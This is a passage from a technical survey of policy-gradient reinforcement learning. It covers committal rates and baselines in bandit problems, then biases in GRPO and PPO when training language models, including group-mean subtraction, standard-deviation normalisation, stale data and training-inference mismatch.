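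They also ran the three-armed problem from a poor start, with a 0.6% chance of choosing the best arm. In 15 runs for each baseline, some agents failed with the minimum-variance baseline and some with one 0.5 lower, but none failed with one 0.5 higher. From a uniform start, the minimum-variance baseline performed very well, although failure remains possible in theory.

The effect also appeared in a grid world of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Chung and colleagues calculated the action values exactly, so critic error could not have caused it. With the natural gradient and a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. The ordinary gradient was much less sensitive to shifts in the baseline.

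### How quickly an algorithm commits

Mei and colleagues (2021) turned this behaviour into a measurable property of an algorithm. Suppose the agent takes the same action a at every step, whatever its policy. The committal rate for a is the largest power κ for which

1 − π(a)

shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, with k = κ. A rate of zero means that the probability of a doesn't approach 1 at any polynomial speed, and an infinite rate means that it approaches 1 faster than any power of t.

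The critical value is 1. If the other actions have a total probability of 1/t² at step t, starting from t = 2, the chance of never choosing any of them is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

If the other actions have total probability 1/t at step t, the chance of avoiding them through step T is 1/T, which goes to zero. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be certain to reach the optimum only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal action.

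They compared the softmax gradient, the natural gradient and a normalized gradient, which is the ordinary gradient divided by its own length:

| Method | With exact gradients | With one sampled action per update | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | Optimum, loss shrinks as 1/t | Converges to the optimum in probability | 1 |
| Natural gradient | Optimum, loss shrinks exponentially | Can end at a suboptimal action | Infinite |
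| Normalized gradient | Optimum, loss shrinks exponentially | Can end at a suboptimal action | Infinite |

The two methods that converge faster with exact gradients, natural and normalized policy gradient, are the ones that can end in a suboptimal policy when the gradient is estimated from samples. The natural gradient estimate is unbiased, but the normalized estimate can have a large bias because it divides one random quantity by another.

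A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that an algorithm reaches the optimal policy. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. The natural gradient with a baseline above the best reward also has a rate of zero, because each update makes the chosen action less likely, and the policy never converges.

To converge to the best action faster than 1/t, an algorithm has to commit to it at a rate above 1. But if it would commit just as quickly to some worse action, it may get stuck on that action. Mei and colleagues prove that algorithms of this kind can't both converge faster than 1/t and be certain to converge to the optimum. The proof also assumes that no other sequence of choices makes the best action more likely than choosing it every time. A baseline between the two highest rewards avoids this trade-off, because it makes the algorithm commit quickly to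 the best action and not at all to the others.

Another option is to accept some risk of failure and do several independent runs. If each run fails 22% of the time, as in the worst of Chung and colleagues' experiments, the chance that five runs all fail is about 0.05%. Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is why practical methods such as PPO often need several runs with different random seeds. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover the limits PPO puts on policy changes.

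The analysis also assumes noiseless rewards and mainly concerns one-state problems. The failures carry over to general problems because one-state problems are a special case of them, but the positive results need separate proofs.

### Sampling every action, or using the value as a baseline

One remedy is to collect data with a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and to use importance ratios to correct for the difference between the two policies. Let εₜ be the smallest probability that the data policy gives any action at step t. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges in probability to the best action if tεₜ² grows without limit. Their theorem allows noisy rewards and any bounded baseline, but it assumes a single best action. A constant minimum of 0.05 meets the condition, and so does one that shrinks as t^(−0.4), but t^(−0.5) shrinks too fast. The drawback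 is that the agent keeps taking actions that already appear bad.

The other remedy keeps the agent's own data and subtracts the expected reward of the current policy. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the natural gradient with this value baseline reaches the optimum with probability 1, and that the loss shrinks as 1/t. The variance remains unbounded, so the baseline must help in some way other than bounding the variance.

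In the three-armed problem, suppose the agent already chooses the 0.7 arm 99% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. The value baseline is the expected reward, 0.698. If the agent chooses the 0.7 arm again, that arm's parameter rises by only 0.002 times the step size. With the minimum-variance baseline, which is about 0.50 here, it would rise by 0.20 times the step size. As the policy favours an arm more strongly, the value baseline approaches that arm's reward and the next update gets smaller. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to exactly 1.

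Convergence can be slow even when it is guaranteed. In one experiment with 20 actions, the best action had a mean reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95, with noise of about 3 in either direction. The agent began by choosing the second-best action 88% of the time and took about 8 million updates to move away from it.

The proof for noisy rewards uses the policy's true expected reward as the baseline and a step size that depends on the chosen action's true mean reward, but a real agent knows neither of these values. The extension to several states uses exact action and state values and assumes that an episode can start in any state.

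In practice, the value baseline usually comes from a critic, and the critic's errors can change where learning ends even if they add no bias to the gradient. If the critic's estimate were always 0.1 too low, the average gradient would still be exact. But in the three-armed problem with a uniform start, each choice in a run on the 0.7 arm would then raise that arm's parameter by at least 0.1 times the step size. That is enough to make it possible again for the policy to choose that arm forever.

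### Bandits with constant step sizes

For the ordinary softmax gradient, later work extended the guarantees to noisy rewards and constant steps. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, use a step size of

Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R³),

where K is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward in absolute size, and Δ is the gap between the two best mean rewards. A constant step size can work because the noise fades as the policy commits. They show that the expected squared length of the estimate is at most 4R² times the probability of not taking the most likely action.

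Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed the limit on the step size in *Small steps no more*, proving that the softmax gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, as long as no two actions have the same mean reward. Because of the softmax gradient's committal rate, the agent can't choose one action forever, so it must choose at least two actions infinitely often. If the best action weren't among them, the expected reward would eventually stay above that of the worst action chosen infinitely often, and the worst action's parameter would tend to fall. Its probability then couldn't keep growing relative to the best action's, but it would have to if the agent stopped choosing the best action. The best action must therefore be chosen infinitely often, and a similar argument eliminates the others one by one.

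This result shows that large steps alone don't cause permanent failure. In Chung and colleagues' problem, the natural gradient fails at any fixed step size because its updates don't shrink as the policy commits. But converging eventually can still take a very long time. *Small steps no more* includes a test with four actions and ten runs of a million steps at each step size:

| Step size | Runs still far from the optimum |
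|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

For comparison, the earlier formula would have required a step size below about 0.00007 in this problem.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that the step size matters much more when there are many actions. It uses a continuous-time model of the algorithm to analyze regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. With two actions, regret grows only logarithmically with time if the step size is slightly below the gap Δ.

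With many actions, the step size may need to be as small as Δ². Lattimore's example has one action with an average reward of 1, another with 1 − Δ, and many with 0. Early in training, both good actions become more likely. Unless the steps are tiny, noise makes one of them gain more than the other, and it has nearly all the probability by the time the poor actions have become unlikely. If it is the slightly worse one, the agent keeps losing Δ per step for a very long time. With Δ = 0.01, avoiding this takes a step size of around 0.0001.

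Lattimore's result is consistent with convergence at any step size, but it limits what that convergence means in practice. The example requires the number of poor actions to grow with the logarithm of the time horizon, so with a fixed number of actions it covers only a long but finite period, after which the agent can still recover.

In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves a regret bound for the ordinary algorithm with small steps that holds even when several actions tie for best. The bound grows as the square of the logarithm of the time horizon when the step size is the largest the theorem permits. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a logarithmic bound for a continuous-time model in which only the best action must be unique. Lattimore also reports that Baudry and colleagues found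 a small flaw in the argument for logarithmic regret in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, and that the corrected bound is probably a power of the logarithm.

Lattimore's proof requires very small steps mainly at the beginning, before the policy has come to favor the best actions. Increasing the step size later could speed up learning considerably, but the agent doesn't know which actions are best, so it can't tell when larger steps are safe.

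## 2024 to 2026: biased estimates in language-model training

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one according to those probabilities, so the model is a policy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the same text with that token added. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 if the answer passes a program's check and 0 if not. Since γ is normally 1, omitting the discount factor makes no difference here.

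REINFORCE would be unbiased but very noisy here, because a single reward has to serve for thousands of actions. Two algorithms dominate the attempts to reduce the noise:

- PPO, from 2017, trains a critic to predict the final reward from each unfinished response. It usually calculates advantages by GAE, so the parameter λ controls how much it relies on the critic.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from 2024, has no critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. (G is the size of the group from here on, not the return.)

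GRPO's advantage for response i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ.

Both algorithms then maximise the average over tokens of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where ρ is the importance ratio of the token and ε is often 0.2. With fresh data ρ is 1, and the gradient is simply the advantage times the score. Bias can therefore come from the advantage, or from data that are no longer fresh.

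### Subtracting the group mean

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the action and isn't a true baseline. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show what this does to the gradient. Separating the response's own reward from the others gives

rᵢ − r̄ = (1 − 1/G)rᵢ − (1/G) × (the sum of the other rewards).

The other responses are independent of response i once the prompt is fixed, so their rewards act as a baseline and contribute zero on average. The expected gradient estimate is therefore (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient.

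With G = 2 the average update is half as long as it should be, and with G = 16 it is 6% too short. Its direction is exact in both cases, so a larger step size makes up for the difference. Comparing each response with the mean of the *other* responses removes this shortfall.

A group whose responses are all right or all wrong has advantages of zero and produces no update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examined the remaining groups. Suppose a model solves a prompt 10% of the time and each group has 8 responses (G = 8). In 43% of groups, no response is correct. The mixed groups have an average accuracy of 17.6%, so the mean GRPO subtracts is about 0.076 too high on average.

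Yang and colleagues state that the error averages zero over all groups. The expected gradient is an average over all groups, so the error doesn't bias the direction of the mean-centred gradient, and the problem is less serious than the paper's title suggests. Discarding uniform groups and drawing new prompts to replace them doesn't change the direction either, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Resampling the same prompt until it produces a mixed group does change the direction, because it gives extra weight to prompts that rarely produce one. Yang and colleagues' correction gives more weight to hard prompts, and it improved results on five mathematical benchmarks. The improvement probably comes from the new weighting, since the gradient's direction had no bias to remove.

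He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28–45% of groups in their runs were uniform. They propose including invented rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation, so that all responses in an all-wrong group get a negative advantage and all responses in an all-correct group get a positive one. This deliberately biases the gradient, yet accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For any single prompt, the bias is in a helpful direction, because making all-wrong groups less likely or all-correct groups more likely means raising the model's accuracy.

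### Rewards from earlier turns

Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO becomes biased when a task has several turns with a reward after each. At turn h, the algorithm still uses the total reward minus the group mean, although the agent can no longer affect the rewards it already has. They calculate the resulting error in the advantage as

(rewards before turn h) + V(s_h) − V(s₀),

where s_h is the state at turn h and s₀ is the prompt. They point out that it can grow with every turn.

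The formula is correct for the advantage, but it doesn't imply that the gradient is biased. Every term in the formula is fixed before the agent acts at turn h, so the error is the same for every action and, like any baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

A two-turn task illustrates the cancellation. The first turn gives a reward of 5 or 0 with equal probability. In the second turn, the agent chooses with equal probability between a good action, which gives a reward of 1, and a bad action, which gives 0. The average total reward is 3, and the scores of the two actions are 0.5 and −0.5.

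| First reward | Advantage used for good action | Advantage used for bad action | Average update in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −2 | −3 | 0.25 |
| True advantages | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

All the advantages in the first two rows are wrong by 2.5, but the average update is exactly right. (Using a sampled group mean would again multiply the average update by 1 − 1/G.) The error does make individual updates vary more. For example, after a first reward of 5, even the bad action becomes more likely whenever the agent samples it.

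*SocialRL* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a version of GRPO that credits each turn only with later rewards. In large groups, its average update points in the direction of the policy gradient, and the correction for groups of finite size G shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The proof assumes a fixed number of turns. The assumption matters because the algorithm subtracts a mean at every remaining turn. If an action could end the conversation early, the total subtracted would depend on that action, much as it did in Marbach and Tsitsiklis's 1998 algorithm.

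### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division by σ changes which policy is best. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the objective for rewards of 0 and 1. Let a be the model's accuracy on one prompt. In a large group, the mean reward is close to a and the standard deviation is close to √(a(1 − a)), so the prompt's average update is

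∇a/√(a(1 − a)).

This is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√a). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same result and cautions that the result describes the limit of large groups, since real groups have noisy means and sometimes uniform rewards.

With only one prompt, the division does not change which policy is best, because 2·arcsin(√a) rises whenever the accuracy a does. With several prompts, it changes how much each one counts. A gain of one percentage point has a weight of 2 at an accuracy of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and 10 at 1%. The weights are symmetric around 50%, so very easy prompts gain influence too. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that the original and rescaled objectives have the same optimum if the model can solve every prompt. Davis and Recht make the same point and see no reason to prefer any rescaling over plain accuracy.

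When the model can't solve everything at once, the end points can differ. Suppose a model can reason at length or answer briefly, and one parameter sets the probability p of reasoning at length on both of two prompts. On the first prompt, long reasoning is right 90% of the time and a brief answer 50%. On the second, long reasoning always runs out of space and a brief answer is right 30% of the time. The accuracies are then

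0.5 + 0.4p and 0.3(1 − p).

The mean accuracy is 0.4 + 0.05p, so the best policy is p = 1, with a mean of 0.45. The ordinary gradient leads there. The normalized update with large groups settles near p = 0.58, where the mean accuracy is about 0.43. The first prompt then has an accuracy of 73% and a weight of 2.26, and the second has an accuracy of 13% and a weight of 3.01, so their opposing contributions to the update cancel (0.4 × 2.26 ≈ 0.3 × 3.01).

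This failure depends on the group size. With two or three responses, every mixed group has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only changes the step size. Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for finite groups, which leads to these end points:

| Group size | Final p | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 16 | About 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Very large | About 0.58 | 0.43 |

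Small groups limit the weight of the hard prompt because most of its groups are all wrong and contribute nothing.

The standard version of GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of one in a 100-token wrong answer. The length depends on the model's actions, so this isn't a harmless rescaling either. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small test of dropping both divisions, using a one-billion-parameter model, 80 training steps and two random seeds. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 0.529 and 0.544 without the divisions and 0.526 with them. The difference is about as large as the difference between seeds, and 80 steps are too few to tell where either version would end up.

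### When a critic is worth its bias

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They judged a gradient estimate mainly by its direction, because optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. They describe each method by two numbers:

- The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 when the two point the same way.
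- The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B).

Larger batches remove the noise but can't raise the cosine above c. GRPO without normalization has c = 1, since the group mean affects only the length. PPO's c is below 1 when it bootstraps from an imperfect critic, but its ν is often lower. If PPO is ahead in small batches, GRPO overtakes it at a batch size of

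B* = (c_P²ν_G − c_G²ν_P)/(c_G² − c_P²),

where the subscripts stand for PPO and GRPO. With invented values of c = 0.8 and ν = 100 for PPO, and c = 1 and ν = 1,000 for GRPO, B* is 1,500:

| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

They tested the formula on Pendulum, a control task in which the agent swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, one in which it makes a simulated robot run. They used an average over about two million episodes as the true gradient. The formula's median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 on, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes.

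The training runs on these tasks used five seeds. PPO had three settings, which relied on its critic heavily, moderately or lightly. In long episodes, the observed return's weight in the first action's advantage estimate is almost zero with heavy reliance, 14% with moderate reliance and 51% with light reliance.

| Task and episode length | Heavy reliance | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
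| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

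The numbers in the cells are batch sizes. Longer episodes and a less influential critic both mostly delay the point at which GRPO catches up. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline and has no bootstrapping bias, scored within 0.004 of the lightly reliant version at every batch size. A critic may therefore provide much of its benefit in these tasks without the bias.

With language models, they trained a model of 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and one of 4 billion on terminal tasks, in which the model runs commands on a computer for up to 64 turns. The scores are average percentages on separate test sets:

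| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

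On the terminal tasks, moderate PPO with a batch size of 128 roughly matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, and used 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. At a batch size of 2,048, all three methods tied, and GRPO used 18–29% less computing time.

In mathematics, heavily bootstrapped PPO ends 1.2 points below GRPO at the largest batch size. Persistent bias would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't establish it as the cause, because all the mathematics runs stopped after 400 steps and the lower score may reflect slower learning rather than a worse end point. The theory also fits language models less closely. The language-model training used slightly old data, AdamW, averages over tokens, and GRPO with the division by σ, which can push GRPO's c below 1. Wei and colleagues tested their account of the gradients only in the control tasks, and the terminal results come from a single training seed.

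### Old responses

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so most programs use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the data come from an older policy, and ρ is supposed to correct for this. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a ratio for one token corrects only the choice of that token, given the text before it. It does not correct for the difference in how often the current and older models would write that earlier text. The same compromise appears in OffPAC, which corrected actions but not states.

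Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long response. In *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) found that after 31 updates on one batch, the ratios of single tokens were within about 1% of 1, but the absolute value of the summed log-ratios in a response averaged between 8.6 and 11.7. A sum of 8.6 means the probability of the whole response changed by a factor of more than 5,000.

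Clipping adds another bias by removing the gradient from some tokens. *From log π to π* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with ε = 0.2, these are tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8. For example, a token with a positive advantage whose probability was 0.1 when the model wrote it gets no further gradient in that batch once its probability passes 0.12. V-trace, by contrast, caps the ratio and keeps the gradient. The paper proposes letting the gradient fade gradually outside the clipping limits, and reports better results on mathematical benchmarks with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Its comparison counts the bias inside the limits as zero, which is true only if one ignores that the frequency of the earlier text is not corrected.

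Xie and colleagues measured how large the errors are in practice. They took a model early in training, generated 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, and made 31 updates with this batch. Along the way, they compared GRPO's ratio-weighted gradient (before clipping) with an estimate from fresh responses by the updated model. They also tested the simplest alternative, which drops the ratio and multiplies the advantage by the score as if the data were new. Squared bias is given here as a multiple of the level that noise alone would produce:

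| Updates made with | Number of updates | With the ratio | Without the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio-free method | 8 or more | 15–27 | 0.9–1.7 |
| GRPO | 16 and 31 | 9–10 | 1.4 and 3.9 |

The estimates that used the ratio were more biased than those that did not, even though the ratio is meant to reduce bias. Correcting only part of a mismatch can evidently be worse than correcting none of it. After 4 to 8 GRPO updates, however, the estimates that used the ratio had the smaller total error because their variance was lower. These measurements come from two checkpoints, both at step 25.

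Separate runs trained a model of 4 billion parameters over a longer period. The ratio-free method, RFPO, also stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than 0.1 in the intended direction since the start of the batch. With one update per batch, RFPO is essentially the same as GRPO.

| Updates per batch | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, RFPO | Coding, GRPO | Coding, RFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
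| 1 | 0.879 | Same method | 0.667 | Same method |
| 8 | 0.861 | 0.873 | 0.384 | 0.672 |
| 32 | 0.824 | 0.875 | 0.235 | 0.669 |

Before training, the model scored 0.678 in mathematics and about 0.41 in coding. GRPO with 8 or 32 updates per batch therefore made it worse at coding. Two more GRPO runs with 32 updates also collapsed, to 0.12 and 0.23.

When Xie and colleagues swapped the two methods' clipping rules, both versions with the ratio still collapsed on coding, and both versions without it remained stable. This suggests that the ratio caused the collapse, but not necessarily through its bias, because the ratio can also increase variance. A collapsing run also hasn't converged, so it isn't an example of convergence to a suboptimal policy. Most of the coding results come from single runs, so the evidence for a link between old data and bad outcomes is stronger than the evidence for any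 one explanation of it.

### Two programs, two policies

Even the first update on a new batch may be off-policy. Usually, a fast inference program generates the responses and a separate training program calculates the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A tiny numerical difference can change which parts those are.

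*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains why PPO's clipping doesn't solve this. The usual ratio compares the training program's new probability with its old one, so it is exactly 1 at the first update, even though the response came from a different distribution.

Xie and colleagues also tried putting the inference program's probability in the denominator, which represents the data more faithfully but isn't necessarily safer. With 8 updates per batch, GRPO's score fell from 0.861 to 0.718 in mathematics and from 0.384 to 0.041 in coding, which they attribute to higher variance. RFPO's scores hardly changed. It used these probabilities only to decide when to stop changing a token's probability.

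Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch is a fixed error or one that grows. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the numerical difference between the two programs from the lag between old and new parameters. The numerical difference stayed roughly constant during training and biased the updates by a nearly fixed amount, like the constant bias on a simple hill, which moves the resting point by a limited distance. The lag could grow until training collapsed, because each biased update enlarged the next lag. Their correction, which includes resynchronising the two programs, prevented collapses that single-token corrections did not. It also kept training with old data close to on-policy training in models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

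*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch between the programs as something that grows with gradient noise as the model changes. It lowers the learning rate when the average response suddenly becomes longer, which it identifies as an early sign of instability. This stabilised training and also reduced the mismatch. If the numerical error were entirely constant, lowering the learning rate shouldn't have reduced the mismatch.

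### A worse policy, predicted in advance

The clearest demonstration that a biased gradient can make a language model converge to a worse policy again involves the group mean. For ordinary rewards, the group mean only shortens the update, because one response doesn't affect the rewards of the others. Some newer rewards depend on the whole group, for example to encourage varied answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean changes the objective for such rewards.

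The true gradient credits a response with its own reward plus its effect on the rewards of the other responses. In a group of G responses, subtracting the group mean gives that effect a weight of −1/(G − 1) instead of +1. GRPO therefore reinforces a response for lowering the rewards of the others.

Take a model that should answer a survey question in the same proportions as the public, 60% yes and 40% no. Each response earns twice the public share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other responses that give the same answer. The average reward is highest when the model's proportions match the public's. In a group of two, however, matching answers cost both responses the same amount. The penalty cancels when GRPO compares them, and only the preference for the popular answer remains. The theory gives these end points:

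| Group size | Final share of "yes" under GRPO |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 73% |
| Very large | 70% |

Gao and colleagues first tested such predictions with a related reward on a model of 9 billion parameters. They had it answer with a single letter so that they could read its exact probabilities. In all 12 runs for which they had a formula, the trained policy ended close to the formula's prediction, with absolute differences in probability that added up to at most 0.018.

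They then trained the model on real survey questions from many countries and tested it on 510 new questions. Before training, its squared error against the public's answers was 0.197. GRPO with groups of two raised the error to 0.491, and on 97% of the test questions the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Team-GRPO, their corrected method, credits each response with the change it causes in the group's mean reward. Its gradient estimate is unbiased, and with the same reward and number of responses it reduced the error to 0.081.

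More training wouldn't help GRPO here, because it had already reached the predicted end point of its update. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help either. Larger groups helped only partly, since with eight responses per question GRPO's error was still 0.179, more than twice Team-GRPO's 0.077.
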